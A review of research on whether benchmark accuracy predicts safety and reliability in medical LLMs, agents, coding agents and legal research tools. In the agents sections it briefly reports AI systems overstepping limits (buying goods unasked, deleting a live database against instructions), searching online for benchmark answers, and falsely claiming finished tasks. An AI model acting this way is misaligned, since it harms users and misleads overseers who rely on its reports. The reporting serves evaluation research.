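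In another test, the models could choose "None of the above" if they could rule out everything else, or "I don't know" if they weren't sure. On average, they chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Adding that option should have drawn some answers away from the others, but on the JAMA cases it did so for only four of the 17 models. Some, including GPT-5.2, gave slightly more wrong answers than they had without it.

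The researchers blame training on human ratings, which can teach a model to go along with whatever the user seems to want. This is plausible, but they tested only models trained this way, so they had nothing to compare them with. They also recorded only the models' choices, not the token probabilities, which might still have shown which answers were doubtful.

### Several questions about one patient

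Caring for a patient usually requires a series of decisions. In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) tested models on 189 cases from China's medical licensing exam, with 473 questions in total. Each case has two to four questions, such as what the patient has, which test would confirm it and how to treat it. A model passes a case only if it gets every question right, so even a harmless mistake means failing the case.

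The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, got 74.4% of the questions right but passed only 48.1% of the cases. The largest, with 32 billion, got 89.6% of the questions right and passed 76.2% of the cases, so the gap between the two figures roughly halved. The pass rate didn't differ significantly between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, or between the 14- and 32-billion ones, but with 189 cases the study could easily miss a modest improvement.

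Although the gap halved, this doesn't show that the larger model was better at following a case from start to finish. If each Qwen model's errors were independent of one another, the models' overall accuracy and the study's mix of case lengths would give pass rates of about 48% and 76%, almost exactly what the researchers found. Cha and colleagues made a similar calculation for their four main models, and the predicted pass rates were all within about three percentage points of the actual ones.

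This close match follows from how the researchers ran the test. A doctor judged that 156 of the 189 cases had later questions that depended on earlier ones, but the researchers asked every question in a separate conversation. If a model chose the wrong diagnosis, that answer wasn't included when it was asked about treatment, so the mistake couldn't cause further errors. The model also couldn't use a later test result to correct an earlier answer.

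Other features of the study limit what it can show about size. GPT-4o passed only 65.6% of the cases, fewer than Qwen 2.5 32B, but a Chinese exam may favour models from Chinese developers. The questions date from 2017 to 2021, so any of the models could have been trained on them. The researchers also ran the Qwen models with compressed weights, which may have reduced accuracy more at some sizes than at others. A test that kept each case in one conversation would show whether larger models are better at detecting an early mistake or only less likely to make one.

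## Does a higher medical score mean safer advice?

A model that gets more multiple-choice medical questions right usually gives fewer dangerous answers too, mainly because it gives fewer wrong answers of any kind. Its exam score is less useful for predicting the safety of open-ended advice, where a model can cause harm by leaving something out. The score is even less useful for predicting what happens when members of the public use the model themselves.

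### Labelling wrong answers by danger

To measure danger separately from accuracy, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy follow different scaling laws in clinical large language models*, put together 200 radiology questions called RadSaFE-200. The questions describe scans in words, so the models don't have to interpret images. Most came from earlier question sets, and 31 were new. A radiologist gave each of the 865 answer options three labels before any model saw them:

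- **High-risk** means that acting on the option could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. This label went to 289 options.
- **Unsafe** is stricter, and means that the option itself supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. It went to 85 options.
- **Contradiction** means that the option conflicts with a short written explanation of the right answer. It went to 342 options.

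In one question, a newborn girl has an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel beside it. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains into the wrong place. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because each would lead doctors to a different treatment. The third is an overlapping condition that wouldn't change what doctors do.

Wind and colleagues tested 34 open-weight models, with between half a billion and 675 billion parameters, in March and April 2026. Each model answered every question under six conditions, which gave 40,800 combinations of model, question and condition. They call this approach SaFE-Scale. The conditions differed in what the model received along with the question:

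- **Closed-book:** nothing else.
- **Clean evidence:** the radiologist's explanation of why the right answer is right, typically about 32 words long.
- **Conflict evidence:** the same explanation plus one distracting sentence.
- **Standard retrieval:** text that software had selected from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference work.
- **Agentic retrieval:** a report by another AI system, which broke the question into parts and looked up the options in Radiopaedia.
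- **Maximum context:** as much background text as the model could take in.

The table shows averages for the 34 models. The fourth column is the share of wrong answers that were high-risk, calculated from the second and third columns.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
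| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

Clean evidence made each of the 34 models more accurate and reduced its high-risk errors. But the radiologist who wrote the evidence knew the right answers, and sometimes the evidence nearly states them. For example, in one question the model must choose the statement about treating narrowed arteries that reflects current guidelines. The correct option is that patients should normally take two anti-clotting drugs after doctors insert a stent. The clean evidence is that guidelines recommend two such drugs after a stent, so a model only has to match the two sentences.

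Wind and colleagues treat clean evidence as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, not as something a hospital could install. Conflict evidence is also easier to handle than it sounds, because the added sentence could not make the question ambiguous or the right answer wrong. The two forms of retrieval are closer to what a hospital could use, but they raised accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.6 points. Maximum context raised accuracy by half a point, while the average time per question rose from 18 to 27 seconds.

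### Did danger and accuracy come apart?

The high-risk share of errors stayed between 40% and 47% across conditions, which suggests that accuracy is a reasonable guide to danger. Clean evidence, for example, cut total errors and high-risk errors by 78% each.

These shares are also about what we would expect from chance. RadSaFE-200 has 665 wrong options and 289 high-risk labels, so if a model picked wrong options at random, roughly 43% of its mistakes would be high-risk. A few questions ask for a false statement, so a small number of the labels may belong to correct options. The comparison is also rough because models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, which may have more or fewer dangerous options than others. Still, the averages give no sign that models avoid the more dangerous wrong answers, with or without evidence.

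Accuracy was a weaker guide to high-risk errors among the four conditions without the radiologist's explanation. Agentic retrieval was the most accurate of the four, but standard retrieval produced the fewest high-risk errors. The gap in high-risk errors was 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 200, which is weak evidence that agentic retrieval is more dangerous.

The share of options labeled high-risk also depends on who labels them. A second radiologist, who had less experience and could not see the original labels, marked 69% of all options as high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. The two agreed on 59.8% of options, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

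The second radiologist agreed with 269 of the first one's 289 high-risk labels but added more than 300 others. If few of those were on correct options, the second radiologist labeled about nine in ten wrong options high-risk. Under those labels, the high-risk error rate would be nearly the same as the overall error rate, so accuracy would predict it almost perfectly.

The test can't show whether a model would have declined to answer. Models were told to reply with a single letter and, unlike in Guo and colleagues' study, had no option for rejecting the other answers or admitting uncertainty. A reply with no valid letter counted as wrong but not as high-risk.

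### Confident errors under agentic retrieval

The clearest divergence from accuracy was in dangerous errors that models made consistently. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking most models each question 20 times, with random token choice switched on. They then calculated:

confidence = 1 − H / log(n + 1)

Here n is the number of options, and the extra 1 allows for replies with no valid letter. H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how much they vary. If p is the share of replies that gave a particular answer, H is the sum of −p log p over all the answers. When all 20 replies agree, H is zero, so confidence is 100%.

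Wind and colleagues count an error as dangerously overconfident if the option is high-risk or unsafe and the model's confidence is at least 80%. On a question with four options, 19 matching replies out of 20 give a confidence of 88%, while an 18–2 split gives just under 80%. A model therefore has to give the same dangerous answer at least 19 times out of 20 to meet the threshold on these questions.

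| Condition | Accuracy | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 8.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 1.6% |

(The introduction to one version of the paper gives 17.9% for closed-book and 3.7% for clean evidence, which doesn't match that version's own results.)

Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval and reduced the share of answers that contradicted the evidence from 11.7% to 9.0%. But it produced as many dangerously overconfident errors as giving the models no evidence. With agentic retrieval, 17 models made fewer of these errors than they did without evidence, and 15 made more. Standard retrieval produced fewer of these errors than agentic retrieval, so a hospital that chose between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that made more of them.

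One possible reason is that all 34 models received the same report for each question, written by the agentic system. A misleading report could lead many models to the same wrong option every time. The result therefore depends on one set of 200 reports, and a different retrieval system might do better. The result probably doesn't depend on overlap between the questions and Radiopaedia, because leaving out the 31 new questions, which came from cases on that site, changed the averages by only about a point.

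Confidence was also a poor way to identify high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, models averaged 96.8% confidence in correct answers and 93.0% in high-risk errors. Without evidence, the figures were 95.3% and 87.8%. Clean evidence made high-risk errors much rarer, but average confidence in the remaining ones was still 85.4%.

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers didn't help much either. In eight of the models, it raised closed-book accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and reduced high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. We would expect this if most errors are consistent, since a vote corrects only mistakes a model makes less than half the time.

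### What the study shows about size

The study's original title presents it as a finding about scaling laws. In a revised version, Wind and colleagues state that they fitted no scaling law and did not separate the effect of model size from the effects of training data, design or model family. They use "scaling" loosely, to include retrieval, longer context and extra computation as well as more parameters.

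The study's plots show closed-book accuracy rising from 41.5% at the smallest parameter count to 88.4% at the largest. The largest model was wrong on 11.6% of questions, so its high-risk error rate can't be higher than that, which is already below the 12.0% average high-risk error rate for all 34 models. A smaller model that makes many more errors could have a much higher high-risk error rate.

With clean evidence, the differences shrink. Every family averaged between 90% and 97%, and the ranking by accuracy was close to the ranking by high-risk errors:

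| Family | Accuracy with clean evidence | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen | 95.4% | 2.1% |
| Mistral | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemma | 94.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 93.5% | 2.2% |
| MedGemma | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama | 90.4% | 3.7% |

Only GPT-OSS departs from this order, with fewer high-risk errors than expected from its accuracy. But these averages don't separate the effect of model family from that of size. Both DeepSeek models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the Llama group includes models with 1 billion and 3 billion.

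Wind and colleagues conclude that the evidence a model receives matters more for safety than the choice of model, because the evidence condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. The combination of the two accounted for another 4%, leaving 43% unexplained. Parameter count wasn't one of the factors, so the 8% for family doesn't measure the effect of size, and any difference between small and large models from the same family is part of the unexplained 43%.

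The 45% for condition also depends on including the two sets of evidence that the radiologist wrote around the right answer. The other four conditions had average high-risk error rates between 9.6% and 12.0%. We estimate from the published averages that condition would account for less than 5% of the variation if the study had included only those four. Most of the rest would come from differences between models. A hospital without an expert to write an explanation for every question could therefore reduce dangerous errors more by choosing a better model than by choosing a different kind of retrieval, at least when the candidates differ as widely as these 34 did.

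A better model doesn't have to be a much larger one, though. Wind and colleagues also had groups of three models vote on each answer. One group had models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, and another had Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3:

| Group | Closed-book accuracy | Closed-book high-risk errors | Accuracy with standard retrieval | High-risk errors with standard retrieval |
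|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 24 to 32 billion | 86.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% | 5.5% |
| Three models, 70 to 675 billion | 85.5% | 7.5% | 87.0% | 5.0% |

When given no evidence, the larger models as a group made high-risk errors on 15 questions and the smaller ones on nine. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared with retrieval. Still, the larger models had several times as many parameters and no clear advantage, which fits the general pattern that size predicts less across model families than within them.

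Agreement between models did little to protect against wrong answers. With standard retrieval, the three larger models all chose the same wrong option on 9% of the questions, and their majority vote was wrong on 13%, so most of the group's mistakes were unanimous. Across all the groups and conditions tested, voting did slightly worse on average than each group's best model.

### Fifteen questions with nearly half the danger

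Dangerous errors clustered on a few questions. When given no evidence, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of 15 questions, with rates from 52.9% to 97.1%. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option.

The published counts imply that these 15 questions, 7.5% of the test, account for about 46% of all closed-book high-risk errors. The average rate of these errors was 12% on the full test but about 7% on the other 185 questions. A radiologist who asked mostly about cases like the 15 would get high-risk errors far more often than the average suggests. Switching to a larger model would often not help, because models of nearly every size made the same mistakes.

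Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key, as they were for many of the questions that all of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed. The questions also describe images in words, and a description may leave out something a radiologist would see on the scan.

### Exam scores and clinical tasks

A multiple-choice radiology exam may not show how well a model performs on clinical work, even when every option is labelled for danger. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) examined how well exam scores predict that performance, using 168 published studies that each compared at least three models. The studies covered 195 tasks and 85 models, and provided 702 results.

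The researchers compared how models ranked on each benchmark with how they ranked on each task, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. MedQA had the highest average correlation with clinical tasks, at 0.59. Benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other, averaging 0.79 among the medical ones.

Scores on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, predicted results well for treatment, diagnosis and medical knowledge. They were much less informative about communicating with patients, managing a patient's care as a whole, and extracting information from clinical text. A hospital that wants a model to summarise notes would therefore learn relatively little from the model's MedQA score.

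Tests with no medical content did almost as well as the medical ones:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.54 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance questions | 0.54 |
| HumanEval | Computer programming | 0.52 |
| PubMedQA | Conclusions of published studies | 0.39 |

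If scores on school mathematics predict clinical performance about as well as scores on a medical entrance exam, much of MedQA's predictive power probably comes from general capability rather than medical knowledge. This fits the finding that one general factor accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. Kim and Yoon also found that models with medical training did not do substantially better on clinical tasks than general models of comparable size.

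The correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how well exam scores predict performance in real care. Two-thirds of the "clinical" results came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from quizzes and board exams, so the study often compared one exam with another. MedQA scores correlated considerably less with results on tasks that used patient cases or common patient questions.

The estimate is also imprecise. Each task included only 3.6 models on average, and with three models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. More than 40% of the benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from other scores. Over half the results came from OpenAI's GPT models, and the search for studies ended in January 2025.

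*MEDIC*, a set of clinical tests that Kanithi and colleagues introduced in 2024, similarly shows a gap between how much models know and how well they carry out clinical tasks.

### Exam scores and harm

The Stanford and Harvard study of 31 AI systems, in which most severe errors were omissions, compared exam scores with harm more directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had the systems write their own recommendations for the 100 cases, and used software to match these to doctors' ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Wu and colleagues then calculated three scores:

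- **Safety** measures how well a system avoids harm, with severe errors counting for more than mild ones.
- **Completeness** is the share of cases in which the system recommends every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm.
- **Restraint** is the number of appropriate actions divided by the number of appropriate and uncertain ones.

Restraint covers care of doubtful value, much like the unnecessary tests in the Choosing Wisely study, but not harmful recommendations. A system that recommends six appropriate actions and four uncertain ones scores 60%, even if it also recommends something dangerous.

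MedQA scores correlated significantly with restraint (0.51) but not with safety or completeness. The study compared at most 31 systems, so it could easily have missed a modest correlation. Many recent models also score close to the top of MedQA, and this narrow range of scores may have weakened the correlation, as it would among the models on a buyer's shortlist.

Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint and lower on either side, across 177 single systems and combinations of systems. A curve of this shape accounted for 65% of the variation in safety, compared with 11% for a straight line. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint of any single system, at 69.3%, and the lowest completeness, at 28.2%. It recommended little that was doubtful, but in most cases it left out something important. Choosing a model by its MedQA score could therefore favour one that omits too much.

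Model size was no better as a guide. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's age, size or reasoning training predicted its scores for safety, completeness and restraint. Larger models and reasoning models had higher restraint, but none of the three factors significantly predicted safety or completeness. The study grouped models into rough size categories instead of using parameter counts, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from size.

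The differences between systems were still large. Over the 100 cases, the best systems made about 12 to 15 severe errors, and the worst made about 40. A system that did nothing but reassure every patient would have made 29, fewer than the worst systems. But the worst systems' errors were concentrated in fewer cases. Reassurance alone would have led to at least one severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with 22% for the worst system and 9% for the best.

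Doctors make these errors too. Wu and colleagues gave 30 of the cases to ten internists, who could use the internet and medical references but not AI. The safest system scored 9.7 points higher on safety than the internists, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. A hospital deciding whether to use a model at all needs to compare models with doctors as well as with each other.

These figures measure potential harm, since nobody followed the advice. The scoring also assumes that a doctor would treat the advice as complete. In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading software was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. All the cases were written consultations about outpatients, so the error rates may not apply to emergencies or hospital wards.

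### When people use the models

In a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of a medical problem and asked what condition might be causing it and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source.

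| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. On their own, the models scored more than 60 points higher at identifying conditions than the people using them did, so that score was almost no guide to how useful they would be. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests in which another AI system played the patient predicted these failures, so unrealistic multiple-choice questions were not the only problem.

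The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details or explaining what matters most. The participants also worked from written scenarios, and someone with real symptoms might notice different things or try harder.

A later randomised comparison, in the expanded version of Wu and colleagues' paper, had a better result with generalist doctors. They wrote plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist, and the plans scored significantly higher when the doctors had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than when they worked without it. We can't tell how much of the difference from the Oxford trial is due to the newer model and how much to the users' training. The outcome was also different, since the study scored the plans against other doctors' ratings and no patients received the care.

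Even among the doctors, many made little use of GPT-5.4, and the transcripts contain appropriate recommendations from the model that the doctors left out of their final plans. If the doctors had added all of the model's recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice.

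## What do audits of agents, code and legal research show?

Developers haven't published parameter counts for most of the models in this section, so these audits provide little evidence about size. They provide more evidence about how well accuracy and general capability predict the reliability of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. More capable agents are usually more reliable, but an agent can fail the same way every time, or pass a test once and fail it on the next attempt.

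An agent can also do harm before anyone reads its answer. When a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought some for $31.43 without asking him. In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average success rate can't distinguish failures like these from harmless ones.

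### Measuring an agent's consistency

The final version of their study, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for an airline's simulated customers. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

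Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The study uses twelve metrics, and its overall reliability score averages the results for consistency, robustness and predictability.

One of the metrics, outcome consistency, measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then:

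outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their attempts. One has a 50% success rate on every task and scores 0, while the other always solves the same half of the tasks, never solves the rest, and scores 1.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1 on outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate model in the study, solved only 12.9% of the GAIA tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest on that benchmark. The score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

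Five attempts are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average a consistency score of about 0.2, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail.

The February 2026 preprint had a more serious problem. Its formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as an almost even split. The team corrected the formula after readers pointed this out, and four successes in five now score 0.36.

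### Large gains in accuracy, smaller gains in reliability

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives average scores for the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability.

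Accuracy still predicts the overall reliability score well. These correlations with accuracy are calculated from the dashboard's rounded scores:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

On GAIA alone, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability falls to about 0.76.

Much of the overall correlation comes from predictability, and part of that contribution is built into the metric. The predictability score on the dashboard matches one based on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). The study subtracts this from 1, so higher is better. If an agent reported 90% confidence on every task, its confidence would be useless for finding failures, but it would score 0.83 if it succeeded on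 80% of tasks and 0.35 if it succeeded on 20%.

How small the reliability gains are is also hard to judge, because accuracy and reliability have different scales. Even weak agents score well on robustness, which is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it. An agent that solves 20% of tasks both before and after the change scores 1, the maximum. Most models already score above 0.9, so they have little room to improve.

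Comparing two OpenAI models shows where the gains came from. The figures for τ-bench are from the dashboard's pages on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | |
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Consistency | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench** | | |
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
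| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled from the older model to the newer one but consistency barely changed, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to how steady the newer model's results would be. Most of the improvement in reliability came from coping with tool failures. On τ-bench, the largest improvement was in predictability.

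(The dashboard states that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors, which doesn't fit the rise from 0.72 to 0.79. The comparison may be with GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting, which the study tested separately.)

### What changed and what didn't

Across the 15 models, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one attempt to the next but carried them out in a different order. The order matters if something interrupts the agent. For example, an agent that charges a customer's card before checking the stock may be interrupted after taking payment for an item that is unavailable.

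Most agents coped well with tool failures and changes in data format. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a completely different search. Some of the rewordings may have changed the task, though. In one set of flight-booking examples, the customer is checking three bags in one version and has three bags in total in another.

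Newer models were better calibrated, but their confidence wasn't always better at separating successes from failures. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at this, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, an airline that sent its AI agent's least confident cases to a person would therefore have caught few more mistakes than if it had picked cases at random.

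Rabanser and colleagues also report that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. They suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. But most of the parameter counts were unknown, so they compared the developers' larger and smaller products instead. Some smaller models may also have been consistent because they kept failing.

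The team also acknowledges that it tested each benchmark with only one set of agent software, and that different software could change the results. It turned off random token choice where it could, which may make agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use. In earlier runs on GAIA, agents could find the answers in places such as a file and online copies of the benchmark. The team blocked this access for the final version. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier project that tested agents on nine benchmarks, also found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

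The researchers argue against assuming that reliability will improve automatically as models do. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

### Safety outside the overall score

The overall reliability score leaves out safety, so a buyer has to check safety separately. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 for overall reliability, even though it broke at least one of the airline's rules on 64% of tasks.

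Newer models broke rules much less often, but higher accuracy didn't always mean fewer violations. GPT-5.2 broke a rule on about 5% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 6%, although GPT-5.5 was 19 points more accurate. The difference is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is worse at following rules. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

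A developer may decide that a capable model is too unreliable to release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Coding agents that repeat their mistakes

Consistency is of little use if the agent is consistently wrong. For *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) took 50 real bugs in five open-source Python projects from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Four models each tried to fix every bug five times, and Mehta checked each fix with the projects' own tests.

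| Model | Attempts that submitted a fix | Attempts that passed the tests | Bugs with a failed fix on all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 always submitted something, but on 19 bugs all five of its fixes failed. Ranking the agents only by how often they finished their work would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5. Gemini's failures were also easier to notice, because it often submitted nothing.

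Most bugs were either fixed on all five attempts or on none. The 33 bugs on which Llama 4 submitted five failed fixes would alone give it at least 0.66 for outcome consistency under the Princeton formula. Finding these failures requires testing the fixes, because running an agent several times and checking whether the results agree wouldn't reveal them.

Mehta overstates the evidence by describing the repeated wrong fixes as nearly identical. On a measure of text overlap where 1 means identical, failed fixes for the same bug averaged between 0.18 and 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. Some of that difference is expected, because two attempts at the same bug will usually edit the same part of the program. The results show that the agents kept failing in similar ways, but don't prove that they made exactly the same mistake.

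Similarity between attempts didn't indicate correctness either. Claude fixed the most bugs, yet its five attempts at each bug had the least text in common. But the number of steps it took varied the least between attempts, so Claude was the most or the least consistent of the four, depending on the measure.

In another test, Mehta repaired the bug first and then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent should have noticed that nothing needed fixing. All four models edited the working code in 60% to 90% of attempts, and GPT-5 did best at 60%. Ordinary coding benchmarks can't detect this failure to abstain because every task has something to fix.

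Simple instructions didn't help much. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing anything raised its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, but the same instruction slightly lowered Claude's. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first barely changed its overall success rate, though it reduced the number of bugs with five failed fixes from 19 to 16.

The study covers only 50 bugs and one simple agent program, and three of its four models date from 2025. A project's tests can also reject a valid fix, which might explain some of the eight bugs that no model ever fixed.

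### Passing once and passing every time

Newer agents still give different results when they repeat a task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 of the tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time.

Sonnet passed 19.3% of all attempts, and a single run would have given a reasonable estimate of that average. But it passed all five attempts on only 13.8% of the tasks (the pass^k measure with k = 5), and a user who needs the same task to work every time can count on it only for those.

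The audit also gave different results when repeated. Sonnet's result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. When the researchers ran 50 of those tasks again under the same settings, the figure was 46.0%. They conclude that five runs aren't enough to determine how stable an agent is. On the same 50 tasks, the other four models' results changed on 18% to 28%.

Sediqin and colleagues then applied their method to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They used five public runs for each model and took the earliest as the official result. The last column shows how many of the passes held in all the other valid runs:

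| Model | Tasks passed in the first run | Passes that later changed | Passes that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The most and least accurate models here were also the most and least reliable, but accuracy predicted reliability less well for the models in between. Fable 5.1 passed six more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol in the first run, but four fewer of its passes held. Across all models, 68 of the 180 passes did not hold. Some of the differences may be due to the agent software, which varied between models and which the researchers didn't control.

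Repeating the tasks on Agents' Last Exam hardly changed any model's average score. Models tended to do worse on tasks they had passed and better on tasks they had failed, so the changes cancelled out. A leaderboard can therefore look stable even when many individual results change from one run to the next.

The audit also checked whether each pass was earned and whether the agent reported its work truthfully. On Agents' Last Exam, the researchers found no traceable calculation behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes, compared with 1 of Opus 5's 22. A user could not check where those answers came from, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. All five models sometimes claimed to have finished a task they had failed. Opus 5 did so on 17 of 97 tasks and Sonnet on 55.

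Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all of the audit's requirements. The requirements are strict, and each model had only 13 to 20 passes in the combined check on Agents' Last Exam, too few to rank the models. But repeated runs or reruns of the benchmark's own scoring program ruled out most of the rejected passes, without relying on another AI's judgment.

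### Requiring success more often

How capable an agent looks also depends on the success rate a user needs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in time taken by a skilled person, before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

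In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made the horizon more than ten times shorter. Someone who read only the larger figure might give the model an afternoon's work, even though it could reach 80% success only on tasks of about half an hour. An 80% success rate would still be far too low for many unsupervised tasks.

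These estimates are uncertain. METR's range for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20. METR later put the estimate at 5 hours 20 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

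Like benchmark accuracy, a horizon is based on an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how consistently a model would complete any one of them.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes, then have a language model write an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools and GPT-4 on about 200 questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

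LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, did so on about 43%. Access to real cases seems to have helped, but it didn't prevent serious errors.

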